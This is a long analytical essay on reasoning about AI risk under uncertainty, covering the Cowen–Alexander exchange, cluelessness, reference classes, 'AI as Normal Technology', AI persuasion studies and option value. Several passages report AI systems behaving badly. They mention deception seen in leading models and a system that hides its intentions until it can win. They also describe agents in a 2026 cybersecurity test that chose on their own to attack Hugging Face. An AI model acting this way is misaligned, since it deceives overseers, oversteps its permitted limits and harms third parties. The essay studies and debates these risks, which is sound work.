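The starship is a good counterexample to the inference from "uncertain" to "safe", but it is less useful as a guide to AI. We would fear the ship partly because we would know something about it, since anyone who can build a ship that travels between stars could probably destroy us. People who worry about AI have to show that it will have comparable power, which many of their opponents deny. The ship is also coming whatever we do. A closer comparison would be deciding whether to switch on a radio beacon that might summon it.

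### Many unlikely disasters

Step 3 of Cowen's argument contains a mistake about probability. Suppose someone lists fifty specific ways AI could cause a disaster, no two of which can both happen, and gives each a probability of 0.4%. A critic could fairly dismiss every item as far-fetched, but the chance that one of them happens is 50 × 0.4% = 20%.

The total is a little lower than 20% if the disasters are independent, so that more than one could happen. The chance of avoiding all fifty is then 0.996 to the fiftieth power, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one is about 18%. The chance would stay at 0.4% only if they always came together. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, the break-even probability was about 17%, so going ahead would be a bad bet at either 18% or 20%.

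Cases like this are common in ordinary life. A man of ninety-five, for example, is very likely to die within ten years, even though he is unlikely to die of any particular cause on any particular day.

The 0.4% was made up, so this doesn't show that the chance of disaster from AI is 20%. If each of the fifty disasters had a probability of 0.01%, the total would be only half a percent. The total is what matters, and a person can't work it out just from knowing that each disaster is improbable. The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes. If the remaining 80% is divided among 200 specific good futures, each also has a probability of 0.4%, and a pessimist could dismiss every one as a distant possibility.

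### What Cowen said afterwards

Cowen answered in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He called Alexander's post a "gross misrepresentation" and said it had left out that AI is happening anyway, that China is developing it too, and that we can't make AI safer until we see more of it. He also said Alexander had not considered historical reasoning, Hayek, or Knight's idea of uncertainty.

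He has a point about the omissions. Alexander quotes the passage about distant possibilities and then skips to "take the plunge", leaving out the paragraphs on the end of the calm, the benefits and China. "It'll be fine" is an unfair summary of the whole essay, because Cowen was recommending an action and gave several reasons for it. But most of those reasons would be just as good if everybody could predict the effects of AI perfectly. For example, a rival who will build the technology anyway is a reason to hurry whether or not we know what it will do.

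Knight's uncertainty is the exception, since it really is about ignorance. If nobody can give a defensible probability, Alexander was wrong to demand one, but Cowen can't call extinction a "distant possibility" either, because that means its probability is low. Alexander had asked whether "distant" meant 33%, 5% to 10%, or 1%, and Cowen gave no figure in his reply. Someone who applied Knight's idea strictly would have to say they don't know whether extinction is likely or unlikely, which is much less reassuring than calling it distant.

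In April 2023, Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution for a refereed paper in a leading journal that uses a formal model to show that the risk of an AI catastrophe is high. GPT-4 couldn't name one, and neither could the people he asked. If the chance were 99%, 80% or even 30%, he wrote, surely somebody could model the basic mechanics. He granted that the lack of a paper didn't make the claims wrong. Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that researchers had neglected to write formal papers but doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to show it was credible that an AI might seek power against its makers' wishes. He thought most people who found this credible would want to investigate it further, whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%.

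Cowen's request doesn't fit well with what he had written in March. If no one can foresee these futures, no referee could judge a model of them. By asking for a model, he treated the danger as something that evidence could make more or less likely, which seems the better position. On that view, the lack of any worked-out model after years of discussion is a fair reason to doubt people who put the risk at 99%. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an estimate of 5%, which someone might hold without thinking they understand the mechanism.

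By May Cowen was mostly arguing about the burden of proof. In an episode of the podcast EconTalk, which he introduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that people worried about AI must make a more convincing case, and that they were too willing to give the state more power to reduce a risk that is far from certain. He later made forecasts of his own. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that most of sub-Saharan Africa still has no reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it isn't scarce. He expects similar bottlenecks to limit how much we can do with very capable AI. This forecast may well be right, and other people can examine the mechanism behind it, but a radical agnostic couldn't justify making it.

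### Equal weights

Alexander's post also gives his own rule, that if you have total uncertainty about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made of nonsense words. The rule is a case of what philosophers call the principle of indifference, that we should give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour one over another.

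But the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. Suppose a new technology will either turn out fine or end in ruin, a loss nobody can recover from, and we know nothing else. The table weights the possibilities equally in each of three lists, using the values from the earlier example (10 for fine, −50 for ruin, 0 for doing without the technology).

| Outcomes on the list | Chance of ruin | Expected value of going ahead |
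|---|---|---|
| Fine; ruin | 50% | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20 |
| Nine ways of being fine; one ruin | 10% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| One way of being fine; nine ruins | 90% | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 50 = −44 |

All three lists describe the same world and the same ignorance. They differ only in how finely they divide "fine" and "ruin", yet the recommendation changes. A loss of 50 is surely too small for ruin, and if we raise it above 90, going ahead looks wrong on every line of the table. But an optimist can then divide "fine" into ninety-nine outcomes instead of nine. That lowers the chance of ruin to 1%, so going ahead looks right again for any loss below 990.

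Alexander saw this fault when the list had a hundred items and the answer was 1%. His own 50%, which comes from a list of two items, has the same fault. Suppose a bloxor has only one colour, and someone who has never seen one asks whether it is red, whether it is blue and whether it is green. His rule gives each colour a 50% probability, which adds up to 150%.

He could fairly reply that anyone who knows a thing has only one colour isn't totally uncertain, and his rule may be right for pure nonsense. If we don't know what "greeblic" means, it could just as well mean the opposite, so we have exactly as much reason to believe a statement that uses the word as to deny it. But we know what "AI will kill everyone" means, and we know many things that bear on it, so the rule doesn't apply to the case he cares about. He doesn't apply it there either. His own estimate was 33%, which he reached by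 thinking about the question at length, the kind of work he accused Cowen of skipping.

Giving outcomes equal probabilities is sound when we know of some symmetry between them. We give each face of a die one chance in six because the faces are alike and equally weighted. If we had only been told that a die would show "a six or something else", it would be silly to put the chance of a six at 50%.

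### "We cannot know, so stop"

Some people argue the opposite, that because nobody can foresee what AI will do, it will be a catastrophe. Neither that prediction nor the prediction that AI will be fine follows from the premise. More often, people make no prediction and say only that we shouldn't do things whose effects we can't foresee.

This version proves too much, because a rule against unforeseeable effects would forbid stopping as well as going ahead. Somebody in the 1450s who couldn't foresee what printing would do couldn't foresee what banning it would do either, and we can't predict the next century with or without advanced AI. To conclude that we should stop, a person must add that stopping is safer, or at least that we understand its dangers better. The plane example seems convincing because we already know that a passenger who stays in the terminal will almost certainly be alive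 in the evening. If the terminal were on fire, the same doubts about the plane wouldn't settle whether to board.

Many people who want to hold AI back have a more specific reason than the unpredictability of the future. When The Free Press reprinted the essay by Cowen (2023), its introduction quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. He didn't think that companies should scale up AI further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Hinton names a particular unknown, and the answer should clearly affect the decision. He still has to assume that researchers could find out without scaling up and that waiting wouldn't do too much harm, but people can check both assumptions.

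### When unforeseeable effects cancel out

The argument "nobody can know, so go ahead" has a better version than the three Alexander considered. Perhaps the unforeseeable good and bad effects cancel out, so we can decide on the foreseeable ones alone. If the foreseeable effects of AI are mostly good, we should proceed. An opponent who foresees mostly harm can use the same reasoning to argue for caution, so both arguments depend on whether we are justified in assuming that the unforeseeable effects cancel out.

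Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, raised it against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Most acts have small effects on who is born later, since a delay of a few minutes can change which child a couple conceives. That child goes on to affect other people, the consequences spread for centuries, and nobody can say whether they are good or bad overall. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) apply the argument to an extreme case, the Holocaust, which also changed who was born afterwards. A consequentialist should therefore find it nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it, and the argument concludes that consequentialism must be false because we obviously can tell.

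The usual answer is to judge acts by their expected value. *The Cluelessness Objection*, from the online textbook utilitarianism.net, uses Lenman's own distinction between visible consequences, which we can know about, and invisible ones, which we can't. Someone who pulls a child out of a river may have saved the ancestor of a tyrant, or of a great doctor. Nobody has reason to expect one more than the other, so the expected value of the rescue is still about one life saved.

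This may look like the principle of indifference again, with all its faults. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in "Cluelessness" (2016) that a restricted form of the principle is sound in such cases. The mathematics shows why. Take some remote effect with value *v*, such as the birth of a tyrant, and two acts A and B. The effect changes the comparison between them by

*v* × (probability of the effect if we do A − probability of the effect if we do B).

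If our evidence is exactly the same for both acts, the two probabilities are equal and the difference is zero. We don't need to know what the probability is, and it doesn't matter how we list the outcomes, because the equality is between the acts, not between items on a list. The effects cancel only in expectation, and the actual consequences of a rescue may be enormous, whether good or bad.

Greaves calls these cases simple. In complex cases, we have real reasons to think that the remote effects of A will be better than those of B, real reasons to think that they will be worse, and no good way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her examples include giving to charity. A charity that hands out malaria nets saves children, which also changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments that this change is good and serious arguments that it is bad. These arguments may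 not be equally strong, so we can't justifiably treat the difference in remote effects as zero.

Whether a company releases a minor update on Tuesday or Wednesday is a simple case. Releasing it on either day could lead to the birth of a tyrant, and we have no reason to prefer one day. Whether to build machines more capable than people is a complex case. We have reasons to think they would help against disease and other threats to human survival, as Cowen says, and reasons to think they might escape our control or give a few people too much power. These reasons are specific to this technology, and we can't assume they cancel out just because we don't know how to weigh them.

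Even a slight imbalance could decide the question when the stakes are large. Suppose the foreseeable effects of going ahead are worth 4, and a remote disaster would do 1,000 worth of harm. If going ahead makes the disaster half a percentage point more likely, the expected loss is 5, which is more than the gain. If it makes the disaster half a point less likely, perhaps because AI helps to prevent it, the expected gain rises from 4 to 9. Someone who can't tell which of these is true can't simply treat the remote effects as zero and count only the 4.

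Supporters of AI might borrow another reply to Lenman. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as his paper, argues for keeping the estimate of one life saved until somebody gives a compelling reason to revise it. That is sensible for the child in the river, because nobody has offered such a reason. But Yudkowsky and Soares have offered a detailed reason to revise a hopeful estimate of AI. If it is a bad reason, someone has to explain what is wrong with it, and saying that the future is unforeseeable doesn't do that.

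*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (Yim 2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that our cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (Mason 2004) had already argued that we can't independently defend treating unforeseeable effects as cancelling, but can't do without it either, because all practical reasoning depends on it. If Yim is right, cluelessness extends to decisions as small as crossing a road. That would hardly help either side of the debate over AI, since a doubt that applies equally to every choice gives no reason to prefer one.

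### What survives on each side

Cowen's doubts count most against people who are nearly certain. The theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend has five steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is also Alexander's figure. At 50% for each step, the result is about 3%. Both results are far below the near-certainty in the title of their book, so a reader who finds every step plausible still has good reason not to share their confidence. The same doubts count against Andreessen, who is just as sure that the future will turn out well.

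But a 3% risk still matters when the loss is everyone's death, and it covers only one route to disaster. This much of Alexander's case still holds. Uncertainty about the steps lowers the estimate from 100% but doesn't bring it close to zero, so anyone who wants to go ahead still has to explain why the remaining risk is worth taking. Cowen's reasons are the benefits he expects and his belief that AI is coming anyway, and both can be tested against the usual kinds of evidence.

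Ngo and Cowen were also closer on whether to fund alignment research than the tone of their exchange suggests. Ngo argued that the danger deserves study whether its chance is 10% or 90%, and alignment research is worth funding under nearly all the estimates in this dispute. Cowen called the danger distant but had already funded some of this research.

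## Deciding what to compare a new technology with

People who estimate what a new technology will do usually start from a set of past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Their choice of cases often determines their estimate before they look at the technology itself. Cowen compared AI with fire and printing, and Alexander compared it with an alien starship, so their disagreement is unsurprising.

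### One rule and two records

Alexander gave an example of this in the same Astral Codex Ten post. People have made about a hundred major inventions since they began to farm, and none of them killed everybody, which suggests that the risk from a major invention is about 0%. But by his count a more intelligent species has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times, as when *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and each time the newcomer wiped out its predecessor. That suggests a risk of about 100%, though Alexander endorsed neither figure.

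Neither record can justify exactly 0% or 100%, because a hundred cases can't prove that something never happens. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a more careful estimate in the eighteenth century. Suppose that every case carries the same unknown chance *p* of the event, and that before looking at the record we treat all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, we weight each value of *p* by how well it fits the record and take the average. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, this gives

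∫ *p* · *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ d*p* = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule adds two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. This gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, for the hundred inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the twelve species.

The break-even probability in the earlier example was about 17%, so comparing the new technology with the inventions favors going ahead, while comparing it with the species favors stopping. Someone who isn't sure which comparison is right could take a weighted average of the two results. Giving the species a weight of only about 17% would bring that average to the break-even point.

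The rule again assumes the principle of indifference. With no past cases, it gives 1/2, the same as Alexander's answer about the bloxors. But this assumption has little effect on the results here. A common alternative adds half an imaginary case of each outcome and gives 0.5% and 96% for the two classes, so the choice of class matters far more than the choice of formula.

The 1% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the same rule gives only about an even chance (101/201) of getting through the next hundred major inventions without an extinction. Few people would accept that estimate, which suggests that the 1% mostly reflects how short the record is.

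### What survivors can't observe

Anyone who counts past human extinctions will find none, however dangerous inventions are, because an extinction would have left nobody to count. Suppose a hundred inventions had each carried a 5% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving them all would have been 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, but any survivors would still see a history without extinctions. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens our survival as evidence that inventions are safe, but it surely weakens it somewhat.

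One remedy is to count disasters that do leave survivors. We could have observed an invention that killed half of humanity, but no invention has done that. If inventions were prone to killing everyone, we would expect a few to have come close. The absence of such disasters is good evidence about dangers that can occur at any scale, such as explosions and poisons. It is weaker evidence about a danger that is all or nothing, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect a takeover by machines to be.

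The species record has a similar fault. Alexander's list traces our ancestry, so it contains only successors that won. A cleverer species that died out while its less clever relatives survived wouldn't be among our ancestors.

### What makes a comparison good

A past case is a better guide to a new technology the more it resembles the technology in these ways:

- **Mechanism.** The same causes should produce the harm. Steam boilers killed people by exploding, which teaches us little about a machine that might harm people by carrying out a plan.
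- **Scale.** The past case should have been able to do harm of the size in question. Bicycles could never have killed everyone, so the fact that they didn't tells us nothing.
- **Speed.** The harm should spread about as fast, compared with how fast people can respond.
- **Reversibility.** People should have had about the same chance to correct an early mistake.

Most of the hundred inventions are poor comparisons because the harm they could have done was too small. Only nuclear weapons and perhaps engineered germs might have killed most of humanity. With two cases and no extinctions, Laplace's rule gives a 1/4 chance that the next such technology causes extinction. That figure mostly reflects the rule's starting estimate of 1/2, which two cases can't move far. Statisticians face this trade-off whenever they choose a reference class, because a closer match leaves fewer cases to learn from.

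Successor species are a poor comparison for advanced AI because they arose in a different way. No species designed the next one, and each change took many thousands of years. An ancestral species that gradually became a later one also didn't lose a fight with it. The proposed similarity is that one group becomes much more capable than another and wants some of the same resources. Whether an AI would want those resources is disputed, and the comparison can't settle that because it assumes the answer.

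We can also use different reference classes for different questions. The spread of electricity is a sensible guide to how long firms will take to reorganise around AI, and the internet is a sensible guide to what happens when dangerous information becomes easier to find. No class is close when the question is whether systems more capable than people would stay under human control, so people have to argue directly about how such systems would work.

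### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that AI's risks are of the same kind as those of earlier technologies. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They present their forecast as the median outcome, acknowledge that they can't be certain of it, and leave out military AI.

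They see a long chain of steps between a new AI method and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and firms change how they work to use the products. Harm arises at the end, when someone uses a system, and people have a chance to prevent it at each earlier step.

The last step is usually slow. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a sepsis-detection tool made by the health-software company Epic, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,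 so in testing it was using evidence that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Hospitals that have had this experience are slower to adopt the next tool.

They also expect existing defences to work against the misuse of AI. A phishing email tricks its reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. An AI model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's, so a model that refused every suspicious request would mostly get in the way of honest users. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Similarly, information about biological weapons is already online, so they think the best defence against bioterrorism is to control the materials and equipment and to screen orders for them, as governments should be doing anyway.

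The phishing argument is convincing, partly because a few missed messages usually do little harm. The same defence may no longer be enough against biological weapons if many more people can attempt an attack. Suppose screening stops 99% of attempts. If ten people try in a decade, the chance that one gets through is about 10%, but if a thousand try, about ten get through. Whether AI raises the number of capable attackers that much is an empirical question, and forecasters have so far underestimated how much models help non-experts.

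Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of catastrophic misalignment, in which a very capable AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user, "speculative". By this they mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through further research. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit depended on its path, and better measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because its chance depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, so more research won't remove the uncertainty.

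Narayanan and Kapoor doubt catastrophic misalignment mainly because organisations try out a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will switch it off long before anyone lets it run a factory. But a cleverer system might behave well only during testing. Developers have already seen some deception in leading models, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as an important engineering problem that better AI will also help to detect.

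Their definition doesn't specify how large a speculative risk is. Nobody thought astronomers should ignore a 2% chance of an impact, and they had seven years to measure the orbit. So calling a risk speculative is a reason to investigate it quickly. Whether developers should keep building in the meantime depends on whether the research would finish before the danger arrived.

Many readers took the "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* to mean "predictable", which the newsletter of that name has corrected. It says that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have typically had unpredictable effects on society, and that the social effects of AI in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if its capabilities stop improving today. Its authors would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" but didn't think it would make clear what they were arguing against. Prospect's *Artificial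 intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objected that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Much of that is compatible with *AI as Normal Technology*, which relies on a view of how technologies come to affect society and doesn't claim to know what the effects will be. It treats unpredictability as a reason for resilience, the capacity to absorb harms that nobody foresaw.

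They also say that there is no useful reference class for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They compare AI with electricity, but they use past technologies as a guide to how things happen, not as a set of cases to count, so Laplace's rule is of no use to them.

### The case for a break with the past

Critics of the essay point to features of AI that electricity and the internet lacked. One is that AI systems increasingly act on their own. An AI agent can take a goal from its user and choose the steps itself. In a May 2026 post, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They objected, for example, that the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines. But they acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

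AI models also differ from skilled people in how easily they can be copied. Each person takes years to train, but once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies, all with the same flaws. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites as a precedent the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many machines ran the same software. The essay argues that this is a reason to have many competing models. That would help against a flaw in one company's model, but less against a flaw that comes from a training method all the companies use.

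Speed matters too, because AI systems can write, search and try things much faster than people. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI is faster, but they think speed is irrelevant to most tasks. Where it does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people stay in charge overall.

The most serious difference is that the first failure might be final. The essay gives steamboats, meatpacking and mining as examples of industries that once competed by cutting corners on safety. In each, regulators forced companies to bear the costs of poor safety, usually after many people had died. This approach works only if people survive the early failures and can respond to them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to come first and give warning, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system able to defeat us would hide its intentions until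 it could win. The history of steamboats can't settle this disagreement, because boilers can't deliberately hide their defects from inspectors.

Alexander and his colleagues answered the essay in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that present estimates of its limits will no longer matter. They also think the essay looks at the wrong adopters. Hospitals buy software slowly, but individual doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone, and according to one study they cite, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. They think the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that the most important of these are the AI companies themselves, which are lightly regulated and skilled at using their own products.

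They respond to the example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, by noting that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. Development was therefore slow because present systems need so much data, and that need could fall. They also reject the claim that "superintelligence" is too vague to use, since some differences in intelligence are clear even when others aren't. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

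Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that Alexander mostly didn't address their argument. They don't think self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because an AI can't remove many of the limits on it by improving its own design. Those limits include laws, institutions and the time real-world experiments take. They also distinguish making a product available from using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. They cite a survey in which 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

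The figures of 76% and 12% probably come from different questions, so they don't show which side is right about adoption in general. The disagreement about self-improvement matters more. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts improving itself. People drawn to their view therefore have good reason to watch closely how much of AI research the companies are handing over to AI.

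Other replies are about motive or mood. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People may well want it to be true, but that isn't evidence against it.

### Two predictions about human limits

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far surpass people, as it does at chess. It makes two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that the same will be true of persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

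*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of persuasion so far. In four experiments, 6,923 people discussed a subject in writing with either an AI or a human persuader. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

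The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

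In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These results don't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People lose nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and giving some of a £1 bonus to charity hardly goes against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity of their own accord. The debaters also worked alone and without automated tools, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. For a fair test, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do something that hurt them, such as handing their savings to a stranger, and no ethics board would approve that.

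But the results count against the broader claim the prediction was meant to illustrate. Trained people clearly lost at a real-world task because of speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor had said was irrelevant in most areas. They had also written that AI would be much easier to control if the worry about superhuman persuasion turned out to be unfounded. That worry is now better founded for written conversation with strangers.

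The effects were also mostly temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they didn't detect any effect on a new decision about donating. A temporary effect could still be enough for a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election, but one conversation doesn't seem to change many people's minds for good.

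An AI system has won a Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that Metaculus runs for its users. This comes closer to the wording because it directly compares AI with people at predicting real events. It still falls short, because people mostly enter as individuals rather than as trained teams, and the questions aren't all about geopolitics. One win may also owe a lot to luck. If a hundred equally good forecasters enter and ten of them are AI systems, an AI will win one contest in ten on average without being any better than the people.

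Narayanan and Kapoor think good forecasters are already close to the limit that chance puts on anyone's accuracy. If so, AI and people should finish near one another, and either could win. A win for AI shows that it can compete with strong human forecasters, which they never denied. To refute them, AI would have to beat trained teams by a clear margin in several contests. They have since added that AI can also improve human forecasters, which is true but makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that may use the best AI can always copy its answer and so would never lose by much. The prediction can be properly tested only if the team is limited to simple tools, as they first specified.

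### The attack on Hugging Face

People on both sides now most often cite the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own (Fortune, 2026).

The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), sees this as an ordinary security failure. Dwarkesh Patel had described the agents as an AI civilisation engaged in a conspiracy. Olson objects that such language treats software as if it were sentient and draws attention away from the people at OpenAI who failed to put adequate safeguards in place. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, also criticises the company's procedures. According to *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Alabi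 thinks OpenAI relied on a single assessment at the start of the test. An agent can gain new abilities during a long task, so he wants developers to reassess the risk each time that happens.

Hugging Face's own account gives some support to both readings. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that the company's security team said a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses. But the agents were faster, and they could try many more routes, replace a failed one almost at once and leave defenders with far more evidence to sort through. The old level of protection against these familiar weaknesses was therefore no longer enough.

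Patel's wording may be misleading, but people can describe what was new without it. In an ordinary break-in, a person decides to attack. Here the agents chose the target themselves, and hundreds of them worked together on it. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition this was misalignment, since the systems acted against their developer's intentions, though it was far from catastrophic. Toner (2026), who directs a policy research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argues in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the break-in exposed a large blind spot in AI policy.

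Platformer's reporting supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI can deprive defenders of useful tools. It reported that Hugging Face couldn't defend itself with the leading American models and had to use Chinese ones, because the Trump administration had made American developers limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release.

Kapoor and Narayanan had already refined their position by then. In May 2026, the journalist Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI really is normal. He accepted their account of its slow effect on jobs, but he thought its unforeseen abilities justified extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some models. Two weeks later, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* that they had never relied on slow adoption to protect people from attackers,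 who don't have to reorganise a firm before doing harm. In their view, protection against misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well governments prepare. They also argued that limits on who may have powerful AI would be hard to enforce because the main techniques for building it are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

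They wrote this two months before anyone heard of the attack and had human attackers in mind, but their point about speed of adoption applies equally to an agent that nobody told to attack. The attack is harder to fit with their claim that harm arises when people deploy a system, not when they develop it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. They could answer that giving agents tools and a possible route to the internet is a kind of deployment, even inside a laboratory. That seems reasonable, but then rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have come too late. The attack also weakens their argument that systems will fail in small tests before anyone trusts them with anything important, because this system did its damage during a test.

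## Asking whether harm can be undone and how it would be discovered

Hugging Face survived the July attack and published an account of it, so other companies could learn from OpenAI's mistake. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead with a technology would like to know if people will also be able to survive its other harms and learn from them. A wrong decision does fairly little damage if people can stop the harm soon after it appears. Otherwise, much depends on whether somebody could have discovered the harm beforehand.

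### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists took up this problem in the 1970s, when they asked how much wild land to develop. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, found that a chance to learn more increases the value of leaving such land alone for now.

Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam. The dam would bring a benefit of 3 in its first decade and 9 after that. The valley is worth nothing to anyone in the first decade. There is a 40% chance that it later turns out to be worth 20, perhaps because a plant that grows only there cures a disease, and a 60% chance that it stays worthless. Nobody can restore the valley once it is under water. The government's simplest plans are worth the following on average:

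- Building now is worth 3 + 9 = 12.
- Keeping the valley for good is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8.
- Building in ten years, whatever happens, is worth 9.

Building now looks best. But suppose botanists will know within ten years whether the plant is useful. The government can then wait, and keep the valley if the plant works or build the dam if it doesn't. That plan is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 9 = 13.4, so the government should wait, even though it loses the dam's benefit of 3 in the first decade.

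Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and economists measure it in two ways. The first, called quasi-option value, is the value of the botanists' answer if the government waits. The best plan that starts by waiting is worth 13.4 with the answer and 9 without it, so the quasi-option value is 13.4 − 9 = 4.4. The second is the net advantage of waiting over building now, which is 13.4 − 12 = 1.4. The two measures differ here by the 3 that the government gives up by waiting. Traeger (2014) explains how they are related.

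The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, names uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as three conditions that must be present together. If the government could drain the valley and restore it at no cost, it should build at once and collect the 3. If nobody will study the plant, waiting is worth only 9. So anyone who wants to delay a technology on these grounds has to say what somebody will learn during the delay.

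Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD mentions spending on equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet. If a government makes power stations install expensive filters and the smoke turns out to be harmless, nobody can get the money back. A country that closes its AI laboratories might lose their researchers for good.

### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

The prospect of learning more about a danger can justify either more or less caution now. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein worked out a general test for which it justifies. The test concerns how using slightly more of something now changes our future welfare, and how this effect varies with our beliefs about the danger. Better information pushes beliefs towards certainty of harm or certainty of safety. If the graph of the effect against beliefs bends downwards, spreading the beliefs out lowers the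 average effect, so we should use less now, whereas an upward bend means we should use more.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this test to substances whose harm builds up with use, such as carbon dioxide and asbestos. They compared two societies that face the same risk. In one, scientists will report on the danger before people decide how much to use in the second period, and in the other no report is coming. The prospect of a report has two opposite effects on what people should do now:

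- People can put off sacrifices until they know whether they need them, which favours using more now.
- People will use a lot later if the report is reassuring. They will then be more exposed to whatever risk remains, so they have a reason to use less now.

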